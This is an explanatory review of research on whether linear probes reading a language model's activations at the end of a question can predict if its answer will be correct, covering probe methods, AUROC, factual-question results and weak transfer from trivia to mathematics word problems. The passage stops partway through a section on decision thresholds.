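# Can linear probes on question-only activations predict whether a language model will answer mathematics problems correctly?

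## What does it mean to predict correctness from the question alone?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text by computing which word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the process until the answer is complete. The usual way to find out whether it can answer a question is to let it answer and then check. Question-only prediction estimates whether the answer will be right before the model has written any of it, using numbers the model has computed by the time it has processed the question. An early estimate that takes little computation would let an operator pass a hard question to a stronger model or a person without first generating a bad answer. This kind of prediction also bears on how much a network represents about its own abilities.

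Researchers usually use a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's activations. Probes trained on trivia generalize to other factual questions but fail on mathematical word problems. How to interpret this failure depends on details of the method, starting with where the activations come from.

### Tokens, layers and the place where the probe reads

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector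 instead of overwriting it, so a running sum builds up at every token from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and builds its account of the transformer around it.

An activation is the value of that vector at one layer for one token. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore yields 3,200 activations, and the probe uses one of them.

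Probes usually read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can carry information from the whole question. The model also begins its answer from this position. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes how the model maps the text so far to a single vector, then compares it with a stored vector for each vocabulary word to determine the probability of the next word.

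Take a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May; how many does she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put three solved problems before a question like this one and the word "Answer:" after it. The model processes the whole prompt, the researchers store the activation from the end of it, and only then does the model write a number. (Their text gives the position once as the question's final token and once as the final prompt token. With "Answer:" in between, the two lie a token or so apart, but both come before any output.)

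Chat models need a slightly different method because their prompts end with fixed chat-template markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. In some reasoning models, another marker then opens the working. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, read activations at these markers. The markers are identical for every question, so any difference between two activations there must come from the questions. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer at each of the last few template positions, and kept the one that did best on held-out questions.

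Many probes in the wider literature don't use question-only activations. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, attaches a correct or incorrect answer to each question and reads the activation at the last token of the pair, so its probe classifies an answer that already exists. Predicting correctness from the question alone is harder, and success is more surprising, because there is no finished answer to check.

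### Making the label

To train a probe, the researcher needs a label for each activation. The researcher lets the model go on to answer the question, then labels the activation 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. The label therefore describes how a particular model performed under particular conditions, not a property of the question.

The prompt is one of those conditions. A model that must give Natalia's total without written working may get it wrong, while the same model gets it right after writing out that half of 48 is 24. The GSM8K prompt of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gives three bare integers as example answers, so it prompts models to answer directly, including the one model in their set that had reasoning training. Lugoloobi and colleagues left room for a chain of thought, up to 131,072 tokens for one model. Both groups use GSM8K, but their labels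 measure different abilities. The labels also depend on the grading program, which has to find the final answer in the output and counts both a sound solution in an unexpected format and "I don't know" as failures.

The other condition is the decoding rule, the procedure that picks actual words from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so gives one repeatable answer. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and two runs may disagree. From K sampled answers Lugoloobi and colleagues compute several labels:

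- The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by K.
- Maj@K is 1 if the most frequent answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- Pass@K is 1 if at least one answer is correct.

Suppose five samples on Natalia's problem, whose correct answer is 72, come out as 72, 60, 60, 72 and 60. The success rate is 0.4, Maj@5 is 0 because 60 is the most common answer, and Pass@5 is 1 because at least one sample is correct. Greedy decoding would need its own run and could produce a right or wrong answer. The activation is the same in every case, since the decoding rule takes effect only after the prompt ends.

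Labels from sampling are also noisy, and no probe can predict the noise. Moreno Cencerrado's group avoided this noise by using greedy decoding. Lugoloobi's group drew 50 samples per question from the smaller Qwen models but only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save computation. For a question that a model solves half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5, so the best score any predictor can reach is lower with 5 samples.

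### Two linear probes

Training a probe leaves the language model itself unchanged. The simplest recipe, the one in *No Answer Needed*, needs only averages. Sort the activations by label, take the mean of each group, and subtract:

w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

This vector w is the difference-of-means direction. With m for the midpoint between the two means, a new activation h gets the score

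score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

where the dot means "multiply matching components and add up" and |w| is the length of w. In a toy model with two-number activations, let the correct mean be (3, 1) and the incorrect mean (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), m = (2, 1), and an activation of (2.5, 4) scores (0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2 = 0.5. The score is positive, so the activation lies on the correct side of the midpoint. Its large second component counts for nothing, because the two groups do not differ there on average.

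Logistic regression fits its weights instead. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives the standard form for a residual-stream activation:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability. An optimiser looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, under a penalty α|w|² on large weights. Without this penalty (L2 regularisation), the probe could fit the training labels perfectly but fail on new questions, because an activation may have thousands of components and a mathematics dataset only a few hundred training questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues leave out the constant b, try eight values of α from 0.001 to 10,000, and then use held-out data to adjust the outputs into better probability estimates (Platt scaling).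 When the target is a success rate rather than a yes or no, they use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum by squared error with the same kind of penalty.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these two kinds of probe by their assumptions. The difference of means is geometric and assumes that the two classes are separated along some direction. Logistic regression is statistical and simply fits weights to predict the labels. The geometric probe has no fitted weights and no penalty to tune, so *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it to check whether a signal found by logistic regression exists in the geometry of the activations.

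The difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case in which a network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature averages out of the two class means, so their difference points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from that direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps on more data of the same kind, but it depends on quirks of the training set that may be missing elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark also show that, with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives the direction that logistic regression finds. The covariance matrix records how components vary together within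 each class.

Both probes can pick up a different feature that correlates with the label in the training data. Park and colleagues give the example of a text collection in which the French passages are mostly about men, where a probe for French would partly learn to detect men. A correctness probe could have the same problem. If a model does well on trivia about famous people, the probe's direction may partly measure fame, which doesn't help predict whether the model will correctly answer the problem about Natalia's clips.

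### What "linear" claims

The idea that a weighted sum might suffice is called the linear representation hypothesis. Informally, it says that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Park and colleagues separate three readings of the hypothesis: that pairs of words differing in one concept all differ along a common direction, that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept, and that a linear probe can measure the concept, which is the reading question-only prediction relies on.

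Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is linear, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples challenge the strong version; certain models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails a test for linearity can be counted as an exception. They propose limiting each claim to one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. For correctness, such a claim might be that a linear function at layer 16 of a particular model predicts success under greedy direct answering on TriviaQA, which a failure on GSM8K would not refute.

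A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the feature. The survey describes experiments on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A correctness probe might likewise do poorly because the researcher chose a label that does not match what the network encodes.

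A common check is to train a small neural network on the same activations. If this non-linear probe does clearly better, the signal is present but a weighted sum cannot capture all of it. If it does no better, that doesn't prove the signal is absent, since small networks also overfit when there are few training questions. Success with either probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it when answering, as Lee and colleagues stress. Settling that question requires intervening on the activations.

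### AUROC

Both groups evaluate their yes-or-no probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it answers incorrectly.

If three correctly answered questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrectly answered ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one correctly and one incorrectly answered question. The 0.9 is higher than all three incorrect scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, and AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that incorrectly answered questions tend to score higher than correctly answered ones.

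AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so it can be used to compare a raw projection with a probability, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. A high pass rate doesn't raise AUROC by itself. If the model is right 95% of the time, a predictor that gives every question the same score still gets 0.5, because ties count as half. AUROC is less reliable on small or lopsided test sets. If a model misses 2 problems out of 30, there are only 56 pairs of a solved and a missed problem, and each missed problem appears in half of them. For success rates, which are not yes-or-no, Lugoloobi's group instead reports Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings agree.

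### The datasets, and two kinds of test

Five sources of questions recur in this work.

| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia on a wide range of topics, such as "What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion?" |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in several steps, such as Natalia's clips |
| MATH | Harder problems from mathematics competitions, 12,500 in all |
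| AMC | Problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for secondary-school students; the E2H-AMC version has about 4,000, each with a difficulty score based on how students did |
| AIME | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for high scorers on the AMC; the 2025 set has 30 |

An in-distribution test uses held-out questions from the dataset the probe was trained on, while a transfer test uses questions from a different dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make the two comparable by using the same test questions for both. They divide each dataset into five parts and, for example, test two probes on one part of GSM8K, one trained on the other four parts and one trained on TriviaQA. If the GSM8K probe succeeds and the trivia probe fails, the activations carry a usable linear signal for GSM8K that the trivia direction doesn't capture. If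 both fail, the signal may be absent, or it may be in a form that no linear probe can detect. The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because the researchers chose the layer for their main comparison using a separate set of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the best layer for trivia may not be the best for arithmetic.

A probe can pass the in-distribution test by picking up cues that correlate with success only in that dataset. A transfer test is the natural way to expose such cues.

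### Baselines

A probe's high AUROC means little if a simpler predictor does as well. The simplest baseline is question length, which Lugoloobi and colleagues measure by counting words. A probe that cannot beat it may reflect only that long problems are hard. A less crude baseline is TF-IDF, which counts each word in a question but gives less weight to words common to many questions. It captures topic and vocabulary, so a probe that beats it is using more than, for instance, the presence of the word "triangle".

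Both are simple cases of an assessor, a predictor that takes only the text of the question. *No Answer Needed* uses stronger assessors. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each question into 3,072 numbers, and a classifier learns from the graded answers which questions the language model tends to get right. A probe that beats such an assessor uses information that the general-purpose embedding leaves out, plausibly information about the language model itself. But the activation is also computed from the text, so a better assessor might match the probe.

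The last method to compare with the probe is verbalised confidence, in which researchers ask the model, before it answers, to state as a percentage how likely it is to be right. A probe that ranks questions better than these percentages do uses information that the model's stated confidence doesn't convey, though a poorly worded request for a percentage could produce the same gap.

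## How well does the method work on factual questions?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the difference-of-means probe with assessors and verbalised confidence on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA. It beat both baselines in 17 of 18 comparisons on three other factual datasets, but the assessor usually did better on TriviaQA itself.

### The experiment

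The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B. Each prompt began with three solved examples, and the models answered under greedy decoding. To test transfer between kinds of fact, the group built three narrow datasets from public tables:

- Cities has 10,000 questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?"
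- Notable People has 16,000 questions asking for the birth year of a named person, with the person's occupation and country in brackets.
- Medals has 9,000 questions asking which country won gold in a given Olympic event in a given year.

All the questions are open-ended, because a model could get multiple-choice questions right by lucky guesses, which no probe could predict. The group also chose datasets of medium difficulty so that the means for correct and incorrect answers would each be based on many examples.

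The group chose the layer using a separate part of TriviaQA, then ran the main test in five rounds, holding out a different fifth of every dataset each time. On the factual datasets, the standard deviation of the probe's AUROC across rounds was at most 0.022.

### Scores against the baselines

The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models. The assessor here is a logistic regression on question embeddings. The last column is the AUROC of the TriviaQA direction minus that of the better baseline, calculated separately for each model.

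| Test set | TriviaQA direction | Assessor | Verbalised confidence | Direction minus better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734 to 0.826 | 0.759 to 0.852 | 0.502 to 0.643 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Cities | 0.732 to 0.880 | 0.663 to 0.710 | 0.500 to 0.758 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Notable People | 0.680 to 0.825 | 0.583 to 0.723 | 0.499 to 0.637 | +0.057 to +0.116 |
| Medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | 0.568 to 0.638 | 0.500 to 0.665 | −0.036 to +0.105 |

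These margins come from the table of AUROCs in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' paper, and they differ from the margins in the paper's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the direction leads by 0.10 to 0.22 on Notable People, which is about twice its lead in the table. They also call the direction the strongest method on Medals, but in the table it has a large lead only for Llama 70B. The assessor is ahead for Qwen, 0.622 to 0.586, and the two methods are within 0.01 of each other for Mistral.

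On TriviaQA, the assessor beats the direction by about 0.05 on every model except Llama 70B. A second assessor, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scores higher, at 0.834 to 0.898, and beats the direction on all six models. But it transfers worse than the logistic regression, scoring only 0.516 to 0.619 on Notable People. The wording of a trivia question evidently helps a lot in predicting whether a model will answer correctly, but most of that information is specific to trivia.

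Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found much the same on other datasets. They trained a small text encoder, with too few parameters to store much knowledge, to predict from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. It reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Some of this came from simple shortcuts, since a model may be good at science and bad at history, and yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. They then split one dataset, ParaRel, so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. The AUROC of a small neural network on the model's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, while the text encoder's fell from 0.83 to 0.58, so the activations' lead doubled from 0.06 to 0.12. On a set of long-form questions, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

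Some of the direction's advantage over the assessors on transfer, however, may come from its simpler method and not from the activations. The direction is a difference of two means, while both assessors fit their parameters to the training labels and so have more opportunity to learn patterns specific to TriviaQA. The experiment did not include a difference of means on the text embeddings, so its results don't separate these two explanations.

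Verbalised confidence did badly, scoring almost exactly 0.5 for several models. A model that states the same percentage for every question would get that score. The prompt asked for a bare percentage and gave no worked example, so a better prompt might have improved this baseline.

The ranking also transfers better than the threshold. On Cities, the direction gives Ministral an AUROC of 0.840, but a yes-or-no classifier with its threshold set on TriviaQA has an accuracy of 0.500. When the direction and threshold both come from Cities, accuracy rises to 0.774. Moving to a new dataset can shift all the scores up or down together, which keeps their order but puts the old threshold in the wrong place.

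### Layers and training examples

The group measured every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger two. AUROC was low in the early layers, rose, and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral, 18 of 36 in Ministral, 22 of 28 in Qwen, 44 of 64 in DeepSeek and 76 of 80 in Llama 70B. The exact choice of layer made little difference on factual questions, since picking a separate layer for Cities or Medals would have raised AUROC by at most about 0.05.

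Research on how models recall facts may explain this profile. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of recall. Early layers gather information about a person or place at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers copies this information to the last token, and later layers extract the answer from it. A probe at the last token therefore has little information to use until the second stage. In LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang's group found that last-token activations for different questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the early layers. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for questions the model answered correctly.

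Finding the direction takes few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues repeated the training ten times at each of several sample sizes. About 160 TriviaQA questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 gave one that worked as well as the direction from the full training set of 48,540. The larger models needed fewer questions. The researchers take this as support for a linear representation of correctness, arguing that a non-linear signal would need far more data.

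That argument is better evidence that the signal is linear than that it represents correctness. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 160 to 2,560 examples cuts it to a quarter, regardless of what is being averaged. A direction that represents how famous a person is could be found with just as few examples.

### "I don't know" and confident errors

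Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although they were prompted to give an answer in a fixed format. The questions that drew this reply had even lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. If the direction only separated right answers from wrong ones, there would be no reason for these two kinds of failure to score differently. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence, and that the model abstains when its confidence is very low.

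This result is harder to interpret because the grading counted "I don't know" as incorrect. Questions that got this response contributed to the mean activation for the incorrect class, so the probe's direction partly reflects abstention. They are also included in the AUROCs, where they are easy to classify.

The group also looked at the most extreme scores for Mistral on Notable People. The correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Wrong answers with high scores were often off by only a year or a few years. That would make sense if the model had a good but slightly inaccurate memory of the person, since a one-year error counts as wrong under exact grading.

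The printed examples are weaker evidence than the description suggests. For the writer A. A. Milne, the model gave 1892 instead of 1882, an error of ten years. The other example, for the painter Kazimir Malevich, lists 1961 against a reference answer of 1962, which must be wrong because Malevich died in 1935. The group inspected these cases by hand and did not measure how the size of an error varies with the score.

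### Confidence or familiarity?

Darwin and Einstein are also extremely famous, so a simpler explanation may be that the direction tracks how familiar the model is with the person or place in the question, whatever the question asks. Cities and Notable People can't separate familiarity from confidence, because each dataset uses the same question template for every name.

The directions learned from Cities and Notable People tend to align somewhat with each other and with the TriviaQA direction, while most other pairs are close to perpendicular. The TriviaQA direction does worst on Medals, where questions have no single person or city whose obscurity could signal that the model will answer incorrectly. Both facts fit the familiarity explanation, although Medals questions may just be harder, as the group proposes.

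Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found direct evidence that models represent whether a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

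These features also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of the test questions. The same intervention weakened the attention that normally carries facts from the name to the end of the prompt. If the correctness direction overlaps with this mechanism, that would explain the low scores of "I don't know" questions.

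A second experiment by Ferrando and colleagues fits the confidence interpretation better. They removed the refusals, read activations just before the answer, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.732 on questions about films, cities and songs. On ordinary web text, it was active in passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature seems to respond to unknown information in general, which name recognition doesn't obviously explain.

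*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on well-known, obscure and invented names. A linear probe scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating the well-known names from the invented ones, which is a test of familiarity alone. It scored lower, at 0.93, when separating right from wrong answers about known names.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extended the test to twelve models and 1,440 real and invented Polish names. He trained a probe to tell real names from invented ones, without correctness labels, and then used its scores to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.764 for Bielik-11B and 0.722 for PLLuM-12B, within the range of the correctness direction on Notable People. It was 0.914 for Qwen3-14B, but that model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 names. A probe trained without correctness labels can thus predict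 errors about as well as one trained with them, although this comparison is across different models and datasets.

Familiarity to a model differs slightly from public fame. Researchers usually measure fame by Wikipedia page views, and *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these correlate strongly with how often a name appears in training data. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to each name. For Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, Brzezinka found that the familiarity score still helped to predict errors after he controlled for page views and type of name, so the activations contain information about the particular model that page views do not provide.

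Brzezinka also repeated the steering experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way made the model write fluent biographies of people who don't exist. But the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations also differed between real and invented names. Whether low familiarity leads a model to say "I don't know" seems to depend on how its developers trained it to respond.

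If the probe detected only how familiar a subject is to the model, it should fail on wrong answers about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues tested this by sorting errors according to how much the model relied on the subject's name, which they measured by blocking attention from the name and checking how far the output changed. Some errors rely on a real association, as when the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city to which Obama has strong links. Others involve no such association, as when the model names a random city for someone it has barely encountered.

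For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe at the last token scored 0.93 at separating correct answers from errors without an association, and page views alone scored 0.87. On errors driven by an association, the probe scored 0.69 and page views scored 0.48, no better than chance. Errors without an association were about five times as common in the data, so a probe that mainly detects familiarity would score well on average. The method for sorting errors somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it identifies association-driven errors by their internal resemblance to correct answers. The probe's score of 0.69 on these errors is still well above chance, and fame can't explain it.

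The model's familiarity with the names in a question probably explains most of the factual result, with a smaller signal about the particular answer. The TriviaQA direction also predicts success on simple sums well above chance, even though sums contain no names to recognise. A more direct test would ask several questions of different difficulty about the same person and check whether the score changes with the question.

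## Does a probe trained on trivia predict success in mathematics?

A probe trained on TriviaQA predicts success on single sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" about as well as it does on factual questions, but on GSM8K word problems its AUROC is close to 0.5, which is chance level. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar difference in 2022 with another method.

### An early test with retrained models

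In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They gave each model an extra output, called a value head, and read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They trained the whole model together with the value head, so their results show how well a model can learn to predict its own success. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and measures how much of that prediction is already in the activations in linear form.

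The labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which pushes the output towards two thirds. For testing, a question counted as known if more than half of the samples were right. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model (52 billion parameters). LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage, and the Python task asks for a function that passes a set of tests.

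| Test set | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic questions than on trivia questions. This is probably partly because the arithmetic questions varied so much in difficulty, from "What is 4 plus 9?" to "What is 622 * 363 - 596?", that a predictor could get a high AUROC by separating the very easy from the very hard. GSM8K problems are more alike in difficulty, and the same predictor's AUROC on them was only 0.624. Adding the other three tasks to the training data raised this to 0.752, even though none of the added questions came from GSM8K.

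Two further experiments suggest that P(IK) responds to more than the familiarity of the words in a question. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as the group added more of a worked solution after the problem. Wrong solutions raised it less than right ones, and solutions to a different problem lowered it. These effects were more consistent in the model trained on four tasks than in the one trained on trivia alone.

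Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) is specific to a model or just reflects a question's general difficulty. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on those that only B could answer. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by five to seven percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both models.

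### Six open models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues repeated the test with a difference-of-means probe on unchanged models. They used GSM8K and 6,000 one-step arithmetic questions they wrote themselves, with sums like 927 plus 855 and products like 531 times 955. The table compares the AUROC of the TriviaQA direction with the score of the better baseline for each model, either the assessor or verbalised confidence.

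| Model | Arithmetic: direction | Arithmetic: better baseline | GSM8K: direction | GSM8K: better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.858 | 0.623 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.499 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.517 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.847 | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.576 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.617 | 0.579 | 0.559 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.844 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.598 |

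On arithmetic, the trivia direction has an AUROC between 0.782 and 0.858, as good as its results on most factual datasets, so numbers and calculation alone don't make it fail. Its AUROC is 0.17 to 0.35 higher than the best baseline's for five of the models, but for Llama 70B the model's stated confidence does better than the direction, with 0.913 against 0.835. These figures don't support the lead of 28 to 39 points stated in the paper's text.

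The assessor is a weak baseline on this dataset. It scores between 0.337 and 0.528 because it saw only the text of trivia questions and could not learn from them that long multiplications are hard. A count of the digits might have been a stronger baseline, but the experiment did not include one. Still, the direction also came from trivia alone, so something in the activations that correlates with failure on trivia must also correlate with failure on arithmetic, even if on arithmetic it only tracks the size of the numbers.

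On GSM8K, the direction beats both baselines for two of the six models, Qwen and Mistral, by only 0.02 each. For Llama 70B, which has the best trivia score, it is at chance. The scores for the other five models are low but probably above chance. The standard deviation across the five test rounds is at most 0.022, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.01, and even Llama 8B's score of 0.534 is three standard errors above 0.5.

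When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on more trivia questions, its GSM8K score levelled off near chance. They conclude that the trivia direction is misaligned with word problems, not just badly estimated. That seems right, but training on trivia can't show whether some other direction would rank word problems well.

### Answers without working

The GSM8K scores are for direct answering, because the prompt asked for a boxed integer and its examples showed no working. The models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right. We can't tell from these results whether a trivia direction would predict success with a chain of thought.

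The format also puts verbalised confidence at a disadvantage. For that baseline, the model had to state how confident it was that it could answer the question correctly, but the prompt didn't include the requirement to answer immediately. A model could reasonably report high confidence on a problem that it would solve with a few lines of working, then fail it when it had to answer immediately. On GSM8K this baseline scored between 0.503 and 0.598.

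Direct answering could make the trivia direction fail because it adds a source of error that may not be visible in the question. An obscure name is a visible sign that the model may not recall a birth year, but a calculation that the model can't finish in one pass may look no different from one that it can, since both involve friends, clips and small whole numbers. This is a guess, and it can't be the full explanation, because written working alone was not enough to make trivia training transfer well at Anthropic. Kadavath and colleagues included worked reasoning in their GSM8K prompt, and their trivia-trained predictor still reached only 0.624, close to the 0.601 that the simple direction got on Qwen. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of predictor, so the similar scores may have different causes.

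### The choice of layer

All the scores so far come from the layer that best separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA. The choice of layer hardly mattered on factual datasets but mattered a great deal on mathematics, as a second set of AUROCs in the same paper shows. The layer for each score is in brackets.

| Model | Arithmetic: trivia layer | Arithmetic: best layer | GSM8K: trivia layer | GSM8K: best layer |
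|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 (14) | 0.901 (12) | 0.537 (14) | 0.548 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.835 (76) | 0.979 (32) | 0.499 (76) | 0.625 (32) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 (22) | 0.875 (20) | 0.602 (22) | 0.678 (20) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.848 (44) | 0.963 (52) | 0.554 (44) | 0.642 (12) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.801 (16) | 0.915 (22) | 0.579 (16) | 0.592 (18) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.843 (18) | 0.859 (16) | 0.574 (18) | 0.637 (2) |

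Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't state which dataset the directions in this comparison come from, but it is almost certainly TriviaQA. The scores at the trivia layer are within 0.02 of their main transfer results, and most are within 0.004. A direction trained on GSM8K would also score higher than 0.548 on Llama 8B, since a classifier built from such a direction reaches an accuracy of 0.670 on the same model. The two GSM8K columns therefore seem to show the same trivia-trained probe at different layers.

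These best-layer scores are somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the layer using the same dataset on which it reports the score. Picking the highest of 20 equally good layers, each with a standard error of 0.01, inflates the score by about 0.02 on average. The gains for Llama 8B and Mistral on GSM8K, 0.011 and 0.013, are smaller than that and may be entirely due to selection. The gains for the other four models, 0.063 to 0.126, are too large for selection to explain.

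The group describes the single layer chosen on trivia as very close to the best layer for each dataset. That holds for factual questions, but on Llama 70B, switching from the trivia layer (layer 76 of 80) to layer 32 adds 0.144 on arithmetic and 0.126 on GSM8K. Layer 32 is the best layer for both, and using it also raises the direction's score above that of the model's stated confidence on arithmetic. Trivia scores level off around the middle of the network, so the choice of layer 76 over an earlier one probably rested on a small difference.

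For Ministral, the probe scores highest on GSM8K at layer 2 of 36. At such an early layer, the last token's activation probably contains little information about the calculation, and the direction may be responding to a crude property of the prompt, such as its length. A high score there isn't good evidence that the model represents correctness.

With a favourable layer, a trivia direction predicts whether direct answers to word problems are correct, with scores of up to 0.68. It beats both baselines on five of the six models, although the baselines had no advantage comparable to the choice of layer. The transfer is weak, but the scores in the main results are near chance partly because the layer used there suited trivia.

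### A threshold can fail where the ranking succeeds

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same threshold problem on arithmetic as on Cities. For Llama 70B, the direction learned from trivia has an AUROC of 0.835 on arithmetic, but the classifier's accuracy is only 0.520 when the threshold also comes from trivia. Accuracy is 0.943 when both the direction and the threshold come from arithmetic.

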